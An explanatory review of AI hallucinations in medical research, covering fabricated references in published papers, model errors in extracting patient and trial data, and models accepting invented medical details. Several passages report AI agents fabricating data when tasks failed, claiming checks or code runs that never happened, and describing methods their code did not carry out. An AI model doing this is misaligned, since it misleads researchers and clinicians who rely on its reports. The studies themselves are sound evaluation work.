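Agnoli and colleagues found no relationship between how well an overview's sources supported it and how accurate it was by physicians' criteria. Checking an overview's citations therefore can't replace checking whether it is right.

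In a stricter test, *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 14 models the relevant sections of four guidelines on heart disease and diabetes and told them to back every claim with an exact quotation. The best models fully supported only 72–78% of their claims, according to an AI judge that saw just the question, the claim and the quotation.

Claude Opus 5 attached a genuine quotation to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% and partly supported nearly all the others. The researchers then searched the same guideline sections for better quotations, which raised the share with full support to 85.1%. The guidelines therefore supported most of the model's claims, and the incomplete support came mostly from quoting too little or choosing the wrong passage.

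Some smaller models failed at an earlier step, quoting the guideline accurately. Of the quotations that Claude Haiku 4.5 supplied, 31% did not match the cited section, even after Zhang and colleagues allowed for formatting differences and words omitted with an ellipsis. A reader would naturally take these quotations for the guideline's own wording.

Zhang and colleagues also describe SourceCheckup, an earlier study in which half or more of models' medical responses were not fully supported by the web sources they cited. That figure is per response, so it isn't comparable with the per-statement rates above. Jeong's 10.6–15.9% is no higher than the misquotation rate Baethge and Jergas found in medical papers, although the two studies used different counting rules.

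### Fabricated references in print

Maxim Topaz, who studies AI in health care at Columbia University, began counting invented references after one nearly got into his own work. He told the Chinese journalist Lin Zichen (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, that he had used a chatbot to polish a commentary and then checked every reference. The chatbot had added a paper that did not exist, which Topaz missed but the journal's editor caught.

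Topaz, Roguin and colleagues' audit, *Fabricated citations* (*The Lancet*, May 2026), covers 2.5 million papers from January 2023 to February 2026 in the open-access part of PubMed Central, a free archive of full biomedical papers. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), a program took each reference with a PubMed identifier and compared the paper the identifier led to with the paper the reference described. If they differed in more than formatting, the team searched for the described paper in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar, and counted the reference as fabricated if none of them had it. A real paper with the wrong identifier counted only as a reference error, so the fabrication total would not include the most common fault in the cardiology reviews.

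Among 97.1 million references, the team found 4,046 fabrications in 2,810 papers. News reports often mix up two rates from the audit, one of which counts papers and the other references:

| Period | Papers with at least one fabricated reference | Fabricated references per 10,000 papers |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 (3.5 per 10,000) | About 4 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 (21.8 per 10,000) | 51.3 at the end of the year |
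| First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 (36.1 per 10,000) | 56.9 |

Between 2023 and early 2026, the share of papers containing fabricated references rose about tenfold, while the number of fabricated references per 10,000 papers rose about fourteenfold. The number of references grew faster because the average per affected paper rose from roughly 1.1 to 1.6. The "12-fold" increase in many headlines is in fabricated references, not affected papers.

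Most affected papers had only one or two fabricated references, and 246 had three or more. In the worst example CIDRAP describes, a 2025 paper about a urinary surgery technique, 18 of the 30 references the team could check were fabricated. The fabricated references fitted the paper's narrow subject and named real urologists as authors. Topaz told ThePrint that publishers had left 98.4% of the papers his team flagged in the literature without correction.

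### Why another audit found far more

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, estimate that 146,932 hallucinated references appeared in 2025. That is 36 times as many as Topaz's team found in just over three years, although both audits covered about 2.5 million papers.

| | Topaz and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | PubMed Central's open-access part, January 2023 to February 2026 | Three preprint servers and a 10% sample of recent PubMed Central papers, January 2020 to August 2025 |
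| References | 97.1 million, all with a PubMed identifier | 111 million, with or without one |
| Method | Identifies individual fabrications | Estimates the rise in references that match no known paper |
| Result | 4,046 found | 146,932 estimated for 2025 |

Part of the difference comes from the choice of papers. Zhao's audit included three preprint servers, which host papers that have not yet gone through a journal's peer review: arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computing), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (strongest in the social sciences). By August 2025, an estimated 1.91% of references on SSRN were hallucinated, compared with 0.39% on arXiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central and 0.21% on bioRxiv.

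But preprints can't explain the whole gap, because PubMed Central supplied most of Zhao's total. The estimate for that archive is 8,140 hallucinated references in August 2025 alone, twice Topaz's total. Comparing shares of references is fairer. Topaz's team found 51.3 fabrications per 10,000 papers at the end of 2025, and each paper had about 39 references with a PubMed identifier, so roughly 0.013% of those references were fabricated. Zhao's share, 0.27%, is about 20 times as high.

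The two audits most likely differ because Topaz's team left out references without a PubMed identifier, which HealthDay (2026) puts at 23% of the total. An invented paper has no identifier, so a reference to one could enter the audit only if it carried another paper's identifier. More than half of the fabrications in the neurocritical care study had no identifier, and the audit would have missed them if they had reached print that way. The two audits would agree on PubMed Central if about 1.1% of the excluded references were fabrications, which is plausible but needs checking.

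Zhao's team did not need identifiers because they searched for titles. They first looked for each title in a large index of academic papers. For those they could not find, they used a language model to remove sources that weren't academic and to clean up titles that their software had misread, and then searched again. Their last step was Google Scholar. Some real references still matched nothing, as they had before chatbots existed, so the team subtracted the earlier rate:

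estimated hallucination rate = unmatched rate now − unmatched rate before language models

For example, if 1.00% of references matched nothing before and 1.27% did now, the estimate would be 0.27%. Subtracting the earlier rate corrects for errors that stay constant, but anything that has made real references harder to match since 2022 would raise the estimate. The 2025 total also assumes that the trend up to August continued to the end of the year.

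The subtraction matters because software that misreads a real reference can easily flag it as invented. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026), an audit of survey papers about AI, withdrew its earlier finding that 17.0% of citations could not be resolved, after a recheck showed that errors in reading references from PDF files can look exactly like hallucinated citations.

Topaz's count is more conservative. CIDRAP gives its precision as 91%, so about 9% of the 4,046 references it flagged, or a few hundred, were probably not fabrications. Practical Neurology notes that the team did not estimate recall, the share of all fabrications that it caught. The count is therefore best read as a rough minimum for the references it covered.

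Both audits are also likely to miss the invented references that are copied most often. Zhao and colleagues' method accepts a title as real if several papers have cited it. Topaz's team counted a reference as fabricated only if Google Scholar had no trace of it, but Google Scholar creates entries for works that it has seen only in other papers' reference lists. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of such entries for publications that do not exist.

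### Did AI write them?

Neither audit proves that AI produced any particular reference. Topaz's team lists uncritical use of AI as one possible cause, along with deliberate misconduct and paper mills (businesses that sell low-quality or fraudulent manuscripts). In one surgical journal, the same two people were core authors on 11 papers in 2025 that together contained 15 fabricated references. The papers covered subjects as different as gene-editing diagnostics and gut bacteria. This looks like the work of a paper mill, which may also have used AI.

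The timing suggests that AI contributed to the rise. Both audits found that the steepest increase began in mid-2024. Topaz's team attributes the delay after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to the 100–200 days that papers take to get published. That alone would put the rise in mid-2023, so the explanation works only if most authors started using the tools about a year after the release. Zhao and colleagues suggest instead that the rise followed the arrival of AI search and research assistants, which made it easy to generate whole lists of citations. If so, even tools that seldom invent papers in tests could have increased the number of invented references in print, because authors used them for many more references.

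Zhao and colleagues have stronger evidence from arXiv, where papers whose abstracts show more signs of AI-assisted writing also have more hallucinated references. The same holds across subfields, with a correlation of 0.44. AI is therefore a likely cause of much of the overall rise. This evidence doesn't show whether AI invented a particular reference, since a careless author may use AI for the writing and copy a bad reference from somewhere else.

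Invented references also tend to be scattered across many papers, a few in each. In PubMed Central, the share of papers with up to a tenth of their references unmatched rose by 1.43 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.018 points. This pattern is more consistent with authors accepting a few suggestions without checking them than with a small number of wholly fake papers. Readers can't rely much on a journal's standing to avoid invented references. Rates were clearly lower in the most influential tenth of journals and clearly higher in the least influential tenth, but there was no steady trend in between.

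Peer review removes few hallucinated references. Zhao and colleagues traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published journal versions, and estimate that 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained.

### From a review article to a guideline

An invented reference can do more damage in a review article than in most other papers, because researchers use reviews as a guide to the evidence. Topaz told Lin that systematic reviews build on earlier reviews, and guidelines build on systematic reviews. His team found a fabrication rate of 16.7 per 10,000 for review articles, 57% higher than the 10.6 for other papers. These are probably counts of affected papers, since the average for the whole audit was 11.4 affected papers per 10,000. The difference doesn't show that review authors are more careless, because reviews have longer reference lists and so more chances to include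 a fabrication.

Some steps on this route should stop an invented study. Reviewers who pool trial results take their numbers from each trial's report, and an invented trial has no report. An invented reference is more likely to get through if it supports a claim in the background section. Suppose a review states that a complication affects 15% of patients and cites an invented paper. Guideline writers might repeat the 15% and cite the review, which is real. Anyone who checked the guideline's own references would find nothing wrong. The audits show that fabricated references have entered the first stage of this route, but not how many have influenced a recommendation.

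Some clinical guidelines cite real articles that don't support their statements. *Med-V1* (2026) used a small language model to check 57,000 guideline statements against the articles they cited, and reviewers confirmed 32 cases in which the article contradicted the statement. These could well be ordinary human misquotations, and the cases were chosen too selectively to give an error rate.

AI could also put invented references directly into guidelines. In *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance*, researchers had two models draft updates to a guideline on peripheral T-cell lymphoma, a group of blood cancers. The drafts looked plausible, but the GPT model had invented 12 studies. The researchers found them because they were checking the drafts for errors.

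Zhao and colleagues point to invented references in the US government's May 2025 report on children's health, from the Make America Healthy Again commission. The news outlet NOTUS found that seven of the studies the report cited did not exist. One was a paper on adolescent anxiety attributed to Katherine Keyes, a real epidemiologist, who said she had not written it. The White House blamed formatting problems, and the government replaced the references. *The Washington Post* found that some of the report's web links contained a marker left by OpenAI's software. This suggests that someone used ChatGPT to compile at least part of the reference list, but it doesn't prove that ChatGPT invented the seven studies.

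## What goes wrong when models handle study data and evidence reviews?

An invented measurement in a table of real ones is harder to find than an invented reference, because readers can look up a reference but can't tell where a number came from by looking at it. Models can introduce such errors at every stage of a study, from the protocol to the systematic review that includes its results.

### Writing the protocol

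Investigators can use a model to draft a trial's background, eligibility rules and sample-size calculation. An invented figure in the sample-size calculation can ruin the trial, though a made-up reference in the background may do little harm.

Suppose a model writes that 20% of untreated patients relapse within a year, when the real figure is 10%. The investigators hope that a new drug will halve the relapse rate, and want an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level. A standard formula for the number of people needed in each group is

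n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the relapse rates without and with the drug. For rates of 20% and 10%, n is 197. For the real rates of 10% and 5%, it is 432. If the drug does halve relapses, a trial with 197 people per group has only about a 47% chance of detecting it, so the investigators could easily conclude that a useful drug doesn't work.

Models also make calculation errors. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on 100 research tasks from several sciences. An agent is a program in which a model plans a task and carries it out with tools such as web search and code execution. One agent counted a factor of six twice when it calculated a study's power, the chance of detecting a real effect. It reported 23%, but the standard method gives about 8–14%. When the agent reviewed its own paper, it called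 this calculation the strongest contribution.

### Finding patients and reading their records

Research staff find people for a trial by comparing patients' records with the eligibility rules. Much of the information they need is in free text, and a model can search thousands of notes for it. In *Evaluating Large Language Models in extracting cognitive exam dates and scores*, Zhang, Jethani and colleagues (2024) tried this with GPT-4 and LLaMA-2 at New York University. The models looked for results of the Mini-Mental State Examination (MMSE), a 30-point test of memory and thinking that dementia trials often use to select participants.

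The study's best-known result is that GPT-4 invented 3 scores and LLaMA-2 invented 27. The researchers counted these in the 309 notes that two reviewers had checked, 306 of which had usable output. If no note had more than one invented score, about 1% of GPT-4's notes and 9% of LLaMA-2's were affected. GPT-4 also reported another test's score as an MMSE result 17 times, and LLaMA-2 did so 19 times. Including these errors, which are also hallucinations, raises the totals to 20 and 46.

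The models did much worse on notes with no MMSE score, which made up 115 of the 710 notes with usable output in the whole study. GPT-4 correctly returned nothing for 76 of the 115 but gave a score for the other 39 (34%), and LLaMA-2 gave a score for 49 (43%). This is easy to miss because the paper reports a "true-negative rate" of 98.7% for GPT-4. That figure is the share of GPT-4's blank answers that were correct (76 of 77), so it leaves out the 39 notes for which GPT-4 wrongly gave a score.

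In a trial that accepts people with scores from 20 to 26, an invented score of 24 makes an ineligible patient look suitable, but staff will probably find the error when they test the patient before enrolment. An invented score of 12 rules out someone who may be eligible, and nobody is likely to test that person again. A study that relies on the records alone has no later test to catch either error.

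Both models date from 2023, and the comparison isn't entirely fair. Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Generative large language models in the clinical management of Alzheimer's disease* that the reviewers created the correct answers by editing GPT-4's output, which favours GPT-4. LLaMA-2 also received only the first part of the longest notes. Of the 11 studies that Adiniaev's team reviewed, only this one and one other counted hallucinations.

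Small models can perform poorly even after training on the task. In *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models*, researchers in Berlin fine-tuned models on 1,900 thrombectomy reports. The best four models each summarised another 100 reports, and 23 to 25 of each model's summaries contained a hallucination. About 45% of the hallucinations put the treated artery on the wrong side of the brain, and 31% named the wrong artery. The researchers warn that such errors could enter research databases and registries if hospitals use models to fill them in.

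The reports did not always state how many times the surgeon had passed a catheter through the artery, and the models also differed in how often they guessed. One model gave a number in 56 summaries, and 33 of these numbers were not completely correct. Another gave a number in only 38 summaries, and 9 were not completely correct. The first model's summaries would fill more of a registry's fields, but with much less reliable data.

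These models had 7 to 9 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and were compressed to save memory, so larger ones may do better. People also make mistakes when they read records. Someone searching many notes under time pressure may overlook an item such as a family history of cancer, or stop at the first plausible answer. *Cutting chart-review time and improving database accuracy in inflammatory bowel disease* found that reviewers working with a model were faster than those working alone, and at least as accurate.

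### Reporting adverse events

Trial staff must record harms that participants suffer, whether or not the treatment caused them. A model could search records for these adverse events or draft an account of each one. It might invent an event, report that a real one didn't happen or give the wrong date. Dates matter because a drug can't have caused a rash that began before the first dose. An invented date, which AI scribes also produce, could therefore make a harmful drug look safe or a safe one look harmful.

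The thrombectomy summaries provide some indirect evidence, although they were not safety reports. Of the 100 original reports, 53 contained important additional information, such as complications. Depending on the model, 13 to 20 summaries mentioned this information, and only 4 to 10 gave it completely correctly. One patient bled during the procedure, and the bleeding stopped by itself. The summaries left this out and stated that there had been no complication.

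For research, falsely stating "no complication" in a summary is worse than leaving out the bleeding. If the summary didn't mention complications, someone compiling safety data might check the original report. But "no complication" looks like a finding, so they would probably record the patient as a case without bleeding.

False denials can make a drug look safer even if they are equally common in both groups. Suppose that 6% of patients on a drug and 3% on placebo have a serious bleed, and a model wrongly reports that half of these patients in each group had no bleed. The recorded rates are then 3% and 1.5%. The drug still appears to double the risk, but it seems to cause 15 extra bleeds per 1,000 patients instead of 30. Doctors and patients need the correct number of extra bleeds to weigh the drug's benefits against its risks.

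### Results of analyses that nobody ran

When a model analyses data, the evidence for its results is the code, the data and the output, which readers of the finished paper usually do not see. In documented cases, AI agents have reported results that their own files did not support, or described work they had not done.

In *An AI Co-Data-Scientist for Prioritizing Candidate Biomarkers from Wearable Sensor Data* (2026), raters assessed reports by AI data-analysis agents. For two of the agents, Data Science Agent and Biomni, they flagged eight hallucinations, including invented data, fabricated images and false claims that code had run successfully. They also flagged statistical errors 11 times. Data Science Agent had run 159 statistical tests without correcting for the number of tests. Even if none of the effects it tested for existed, about eight tests would be expected to reach significance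 by chance. The paper presents a rival system, so its developers had an interest in showing that other agents fail.

Agents sometimes invent data because they can't complete a task. In *PRBench* (2026), agents tried to reproduce published physics results. They repeatedly wrote plausible simulation code that failed or ran too slowly, then filled the required output files with fixed values, rough approximations or manually fitted curves instead of finding the fault. The files had the right format, so the fabrication was hard to see without reading the code.

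Something similar happened when an agent tested by Fei and colleagues ran a meta-analysis, which pools the results of several studies, on weight gain, apparently in poultry. The tool it used to read one paper returned a message that the numbers were in image-based tables and that it could not "fabricate or estimate" them. The agent then assumed a baseline weight, used it to make up group averages and pooled them with the other trials. It reported a statistically significant loss at one dose (p = 0.047). Fei and colleagues consider this a borderline case because the agent also used some real values and called the step a "reconstruction". But its main conclusion still depended on made-up measurements.

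Another agent, studying historical texts about heredity, reported that it had checked its results by cataloguing every relevant statement in two books, 30 in one and 14 in the other. Its files contained no such catalogue. An automated grader that did not compare the report with the code gave the work full marks.

Fei and colleagues ran each of their 100 tasks with eight combinations of model and software, for 800 runs in all. A separate AI agent, which they had compared with human experts on 50 runs, checked for failures. It found invented results in 3 of 100 runs for Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5, but in 36 of 100 for Qwen3.7-Max. Other mismatches were common with every model. In 72.1% of all runs, the code did not carry out the method that the agent being tested described. In 82.5%, that agent identified a serious problem in its own work but left the conclusion unchanged.

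Many unsupported numbers are real results that have been mislabelled. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) checked 211 numerical results in 18 papers that AI agents had written in fields such as physics and chemistry, and found that 53 had no proper support. The agents' files contained 47 of these 53, but for a different experiment, run or measure. For example, one paper reported a success score of 0.9992 for its new method, but that was the score of the method it was meant to beat. The equivalent in a clinical trial would be reporting the placebo group's result as the drug's. Alfaqeeh and colleagues could not trace the other six numbers to the files, but they classified none of them as fabricated, because some came from earlier publications or from calculations that the agent may not have saved.

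People checking an agent's work have to establish which analysis produced each reported number. In the same study, a check that only searched the files for the number accepted 87–95% of the unsupported ones.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), researchers read all the code and model output behind two agent-written papers and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results. The agents had started with more marketable claims and dropped them in favour of negative findings. Two papers on AI research are too few to show how often agents report their results faithfully. *Practical Use of Advanced AI Frameworks on Real-Life Scientific Problems* cites an evaluation of Kosmos, an agent that searches literature and analyses data, in which independent scientists rated only 79.4% of the statements in its reports as accurate.

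### Extracting data for a systematic review

*What doctors need to know about AI's rising role in medical research* (Marshall, 2026) describes a system of up to 37,000 AI agents that can review published clinical trials. If such a system hallucinates an entry while extracting data for a systematic review, the error could change the estimate that doctors use to choose a treatment.

The strongest evidence on accuracy comes from Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model*. In six ongoing systematic reviews, they compared data extracted by a version of Claude and checked by a person with data extracted entirely by people. Adjudicators who did not know which method had produced an entry judged the differences.

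| | Claude, checked by a person | People only |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect entries | 9.0% | 11.0% |
| Major errors | 2.5% | 2.7% |

The AI-assisted method also saved a median of 41 minutes per study. Missed data were the most common error with both methods. The 63 studies had 9,341 data items, or about 148 each, so a major-error rate of 2.5% means between three and four major errors per study. The results describe Claude's work after a person had corrected it, so they don't show how accurate the model was alone. The versions of Claude were also old by the time the study appeared.

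*Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* reports a much larger advantage for AI. In a test run by its developers, the otto-SR system extracted 93.1% of 4,495 data points correctly, compared with 79.7% for graduate-level researchers. The developers also used otto-SR to repeat and update 12 published reviews, with two people checking every discrepancy. The main result became statistically significant in two reviews and stopped being significant in one. This was partly because the system found more eligible studies (114, compared with 64 in the original reviews), so the changes don't show that the original reviewers extracted data wrongly.

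Human accuracy is hard to measure, partly because people disagree about the right answer. *Core open science practices in major medical journals* cites error rates from 15% to over 40% when one person extracts data. In that paper's project, two trained people coded each article independently. The team later checked some of the labels for whether authors had shared their data and corrected about a third of them, mostly because the coders had understood the definition differently. When reference answers contain errors like these, a test may mark a model's correct answer wrong or accept an incorrect one.

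The error rate also depends on the type of information:

- In *AI-driven evidence synthesis*, Claude got 94.8% of 1,873 items from ten trials right, but only 78.0% of those describing participants at the start of the trial.
- *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Systematic Literature Reviews in Metabolic Phenotyping* reports 92.0% accuracy on average and 57.6% for the time between a Covid infection and joining the study.
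- In *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR*, a health-economics review, 13.4% of all entries were incorrect, compared with 25.4% of entries about costs.

A reviewer who knows only the average would probably trust the hardest items too much.

Fabrications are a minority of the errors models make with study data. *What Level of Automation is "Good Enough"?* (2025) found that the data models extracted for meta-analyses were usually correct, but that the models left out a lot. Helms Andersen, Marcussen and colleagues, in *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction*, counted seven confabulations by two AI tools, about 4% of the extracted data. In *ChatGPT-4o can serve as the second rater for data extraction*, 5.2% of the model's answers were completely false. False answers were more common when the article had not reported the item,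 as in the dementia notes.

Models also summarise trials for people who won't read the full reports. *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries* (Stenzl, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on abstracts about prostate cancer. A panel of five models judged 9.6% of the facts in these summaries to be hallucinations, compared with 40.6% in plain-language summaries that people had written about other papers. The comparison is weak because the panel checked both sets against titles and abstracts only, so an accurate explanation of a disease that a person had added for lay readers would have counted as a hallucination. Some of the researchers work for Pfizer or for Digital Science, a research-technology company.

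### One invented number in a meta-analysis

In this invented example, five trials test whether a drug prevents infections after surgery. The report of trial E gives the number of people on placebo who had an infection, 30 of 200, but not the number for the drug group. The true number, which only the investigators know, is 28. A model extracting the data enters 14.

A common way to pool such trials starts with the risk ratio (RR), which is the infection rate on the drug divided by the rate on placebo. A ratio of 1 means no difference. If a of n₁ people on the drug and c of n₂ on placebo have an infection, the variance of the ratio's logarithm is about

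v = 1/a − 1/n₁ + 1/c − 1/n₂.

Each trial gets a weight of w = 1/v, so that more precise trials count for more.

| Trial | Infections on drug | Infections on placebo | Risk ratio | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 of 100 | 15 of 100 | 0.80 | 7.7 |
| B | 18 of 150 | 22 of 150 | 0.82 | 11.4 |
| C | 9 of 80 | 10 of 80 | 0.90 | 5.4 |
| D | 25 of 200 | 29 of 200 | 0.86 | 15.5 |
| E, true number | 28 of 200 | 30 of 200 | 0.93 | 16.9 |
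| E, invented number | 14 of 200 | 30 of 200 | 0.47 | 10.6 |

The pooled logarithm is the weighted average, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.96/√Σw on either side:

ln RR = Σ(w × ln RR of each trial) / Σw.

Converting back from logarithms gives these results:

| Entry for trial E | Pooled risk ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 28 (true) | 0.87 | 0.67 to 1.13 |
| Blank, so the reviewers leave the trial out | 0.84 | 0.62 to 1.15 |
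| 14 (invented) | 0.74 | 0.57 to 0.98 |

The invented number changes the review's conclusion. With the true number, the interval includes 1, so the trials don't show that the drug works. With 14, the interval lies entirely below 1, and the review would report that the drug prevents about a quarter of infections. The conclusion depends on which number the model invents, since with 17 the interval would still have just included 1.

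I², the usual statistical check for disagreement between trials, would not have revealed the error. It estimates the percentage of variation in results beyond what chance would produce. Even with the invented number, I² is 0% here because small trials often differ this much by chance.

### Errors that lean one way

Random errors in a dataset partly cancel out when the values are averaged. If the errors have an average of b and a spread of σ, the average of n recorded values is off by b, plus or minus about σ/√n. With 400 patients, random errors with a spread of three points on the MMSE add about 0.15 points of uncertainty to the average score. But if every score is one point too low, the average is also one point too low, however many patients the study includes.

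Confusing two tests can cause this kind of one-sided error. The Montreal Cognitive Assessment (MoCA) and the Mini-Mental State Examination (MMSE) are both scored out of 30, but people usually score lower on the MoCA. A model that reported MoCA results as MMSE results would therefore tend to make patients look more impaired than they are. In a trial, the error would largely cancel out of the comparison if it were equally common in both groups, but not if, for example, one group's records contained more MoCA results.

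Random errors can still hide a real difference. Strokes on the left side of the brain affect speech more often than those on the right. Suppose that a registry contains equal numbers of each, and a model swaps the side at random in a quarter of cases. If L and R are the true rates of speech problems, the recorded difference is

(0.75L + 0.25R) − (0.25L + 0.75R) = 0.5(L − R),

or half the real one. This is why random errors mostly blur a result. They make a real difference harder to detect, but are less likely than a consistent lean to create one that doesn't exist.

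A single model's errors may be especially likely to lean in one direction, because it processes every record with the same prompt. In *Bridging the computational-experimental gap*, Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) had a model read abstracts about existing drugs and Alzheimer's disease and label the evidence in each as positive, neutral or negative. Human experts agreed with 41 of the 50 labels that the team audited. In all nine disagreements, the model was more cautious than the experts, choosing "neutral" where they saw weak or indirect positive evidence.

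The team found no fabrications in the audit, which is encouraging, but a model that has to choose one of three labels has little opportunity to invent anything, and a sample of 50 can't rule out a rate of up to about 6%. Cautious errors can also cause researchers to miss promising drugs. Carmustine, a chemotherapy drug, made Li and colleagues' shortlist based on two abstracts, one positive and one neutral, so a single cautious error would have removed it.

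### Why a blank is better than a guess

In the infection example, reviewers who saw a blank for trial E could have written to the investigators and perhaps obtained the true number. They could also have tested how much the result changed under different assumptions, or left the trial out and accepted a wider interval. The invented number removed any reason to do these things. It also made the interval narrower than it would have been without trial E, even though it added no real information.

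Missing values can also bias a review, because investigators may be less likely to report disappointing results. But reviewers can count the missing values and warn readers about them. Statisticians sometimes fill the gaps with estimates, using methods that label the values as estimates and widen the confidence interval to reflect the added uncertainty. If a model puts an invented value in the table, nothing marks it as an estimate or widens the confidence interval to account for it.

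Even when a model flags a substitution, the substituted value can be misread if the model's comment is lost. *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction* (2026), a plan for testing Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 100 trials in children, gives an example of a comment a model might add: "mean age was not available, therefore I provided median age". Someone who reads that comment can decide whether the median is acceptable. If the spreadsheet keeps only the number, the next person to use it will mistake the median for the mean.

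## How reliable are answers to medical questions, and what if the question contains a falsehood?

Recent models rarely hallucinate when they answer ordinary patient questions with web search on, but models can do far worse when the question contains a falsehood. In an October 2026 study, orthopaedic specialists found hallucinations in 8 of 432 answers about a hip disease (1.9%). In a 2025 test, GPT-5 accepted an invented medical detail in 65% of runs. GPT-5 is older than the models in the hip study, so progress may explain part of the gap.

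### Eleven models and seven tasks

Kim and colleagues tested seven general-purpose models and four trained specifically for medicine. They counted an error as a hallucination only if it could alter a clinical decision. In the latest revision of their paper, the median share of responses without hallucinations was 76.6% for the general-purpose models and 51.3% for the medical models.

The seven tasks come from a benchmark called Med-HALT. Three of them test reasoning:

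- The model sees an exam question with a randomly chosen answer marked as correct, and has to judge whether it really is.
- The model sees a multiple-choice question with no correct option, and has to say so.
- The model sees a nonsensical medical question, and has to recognise it as one.

The other four test memory. The model has to give a paper's title from its PubMed number or link, or the link from a title or abstract.

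The 76.6% figure is a poor estimate of how often a model answers ordinary medical questions reliably. People rarely ask a chatbot to recite a PubMed link from memory, and all three reasoning tasks are designed to mislead the model.

The gap between the two groups doesn't prove that medical training is useless. The medical models in an earlier version of the paper included two with only 13 billion parameters, built on Meta's Llama, and the commercial models were almost certainly much larger. To isolate the effect of medical training, researchers would have to test the same model before and after it.

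Adding the words "Let's think step by step" to each question significantly reduced hallucinations in 86.4% of the researchers' comparisons. Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 87.6% hallucination-free responses to more than 97%, so its failures fell by at least three quarters. A plausible reason is that, on these tasks, a model that works through the options one by one has more chances to detect that none of them fits. Many newer models reason this way without the instruction, so adding it may now help less.

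Physicians traced 64–72% of the remaining hallucinations to faulty causal or temporal reasoning, but that range is probably approximate, judging by the earlier version of the paper. In that version, seven medically trained annotators reviewed models' responses to 20 published case reports. One of the three tasks was to put the events of a case in order, which gives a model many chances to get the timing wrong.

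The annotators also disagreed a lot. On a scale where 1 means identical labels, their agreement averaged 0.27 for the type of hallucination and 0.35 for its risk. In one case, GPT-4o wrote a timeline for a man with leg weakness, bruising and lost teeth. One annotator objected that the timeline left out his gastric bypass six years earlier, another that it ignored the timing of his visits to the doctor, and a third that it put findings from the clinic and the emergency department at the wrong times. If the later audit relied on similar judgments, another panel could easily have reached a different percentage.

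### Who answered the survey

Kim and colleagues also ran an online survey between September and December 2024, which 70 people completed. The latest revision of their paper describes the respondents as clinicians and reports that 91.8% had encountered a medical hallucination and 84.7% thought hallucinations could harm patients.

Most of the survey's respondents were probably not practising doctors. The earlier version lists the occupations of all 75: 29 medical researchers, 23 physicians, 15 data scientists or analysts, 5 biomedical engineers and 3 others. This makes the survey more relevant to research than its description suggests. Respondents most often mentioned hallucinations in literature reviews (38) and data analysis (25), followed by drafting papers (16), diagnosis (15) and treatment recommendations (13).

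The 91.8% figure is a poor measure of how often models hallucinate. Forty of the participants used AI tools every day, and someone who reads one answer a day for a year has a 97% chance of seeing at least one hallucination even if only 1% of answers contain one. People with strong views about AI may also have been more likely to respond. Of the 59 participants who rated how much hallucinations had affected them, 52 chose moderate, low or no impact, and 7 chose high or very high.

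### One invented detail per case

Mahmud Omar and colleagues at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital group and medical school, tested how six language models respond when a question contains a falsehood. They wrote 300 fictional patient cases, each with one invented disease, symptom or test among otherwise normal details. They gave the models the cases first without guidance, then with a one-line caution that the information might be inaccurate.

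The made-up medical terms sounded real. HealthDay's *AI Chatbots Easily Misled by Fake Medical Info* mentions a blood test called "serum neurostatin" and a "cardiac spiral sign". One chatbot response described the non-existent Helkand Disease as a rare genetic disorder that causes diarrhoea and poor absorption of food.

Models elaborated on the invented detail in 50% to 82% of responses, depending on the model. Medical Economics (2025) gives a maximum of 83% for models without safeguards. The one-line caution cut the errors nearly in half, according to Eyal Klang, one of the senior researchers. Even if its errors fell by a full half, a model that started at 82% would still accept the invented detail in about two in five cases.

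The team later repeated the test on GPT-5 (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025, *New Model, Old Risks?*). It adopted or elaborated on the fabricated detail in 65% of runs, compared with 53% for the older GPT-4o. With a single warning prompt, GPT-5's rate fell to 7.67%. In most of the runs where GPT-5 accepted the detail, it therefore seems to have had enough knowledge to question it, but didn't use that knowledge without the warning.

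This test may overstate how well the warning would work in a clinic. Every case contained a made-up detail, so a model that questioned every unfamiliar term would have scored perfectly. A doctor would also want to know how often the warning makes a model doubt a real but rare disease.

Whether an answer is an error also depends on what the user wanted. If a doctor asks for a summary of a case, a model that writes "serum neurostatin was raised" has reported its source faithfully. If it goes on to explain what a raised level means for the patient, it has fabricated the explanation. The count includes both answers, because it covers any that "adopted or elaborated" on the falsehood.

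Researchers can test models with non-existent terms without having to argue about the right answer. In *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, Allaf and Ozcan (2026) put 100 orthodontic questions to five models, including 45 that named something non-existent so that any substantive elaboration would be unsupported. They also graded the responses by severity, because a plain hallucination rate gives an invented citation the same weight as an invented treatment protocol, which could do much more damage if a clinician acted on it.

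False claims may be harder for a model to catch when they use only familiar words, since they contain no strange name to signal the error. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes a February 2026 study that tested nine leading models with more than a million prompts. The researchers placed false medical claims in realistic hospital notes and social-media discussions, and found that the models could repeat them as if they were true.

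### A disease that nobody has

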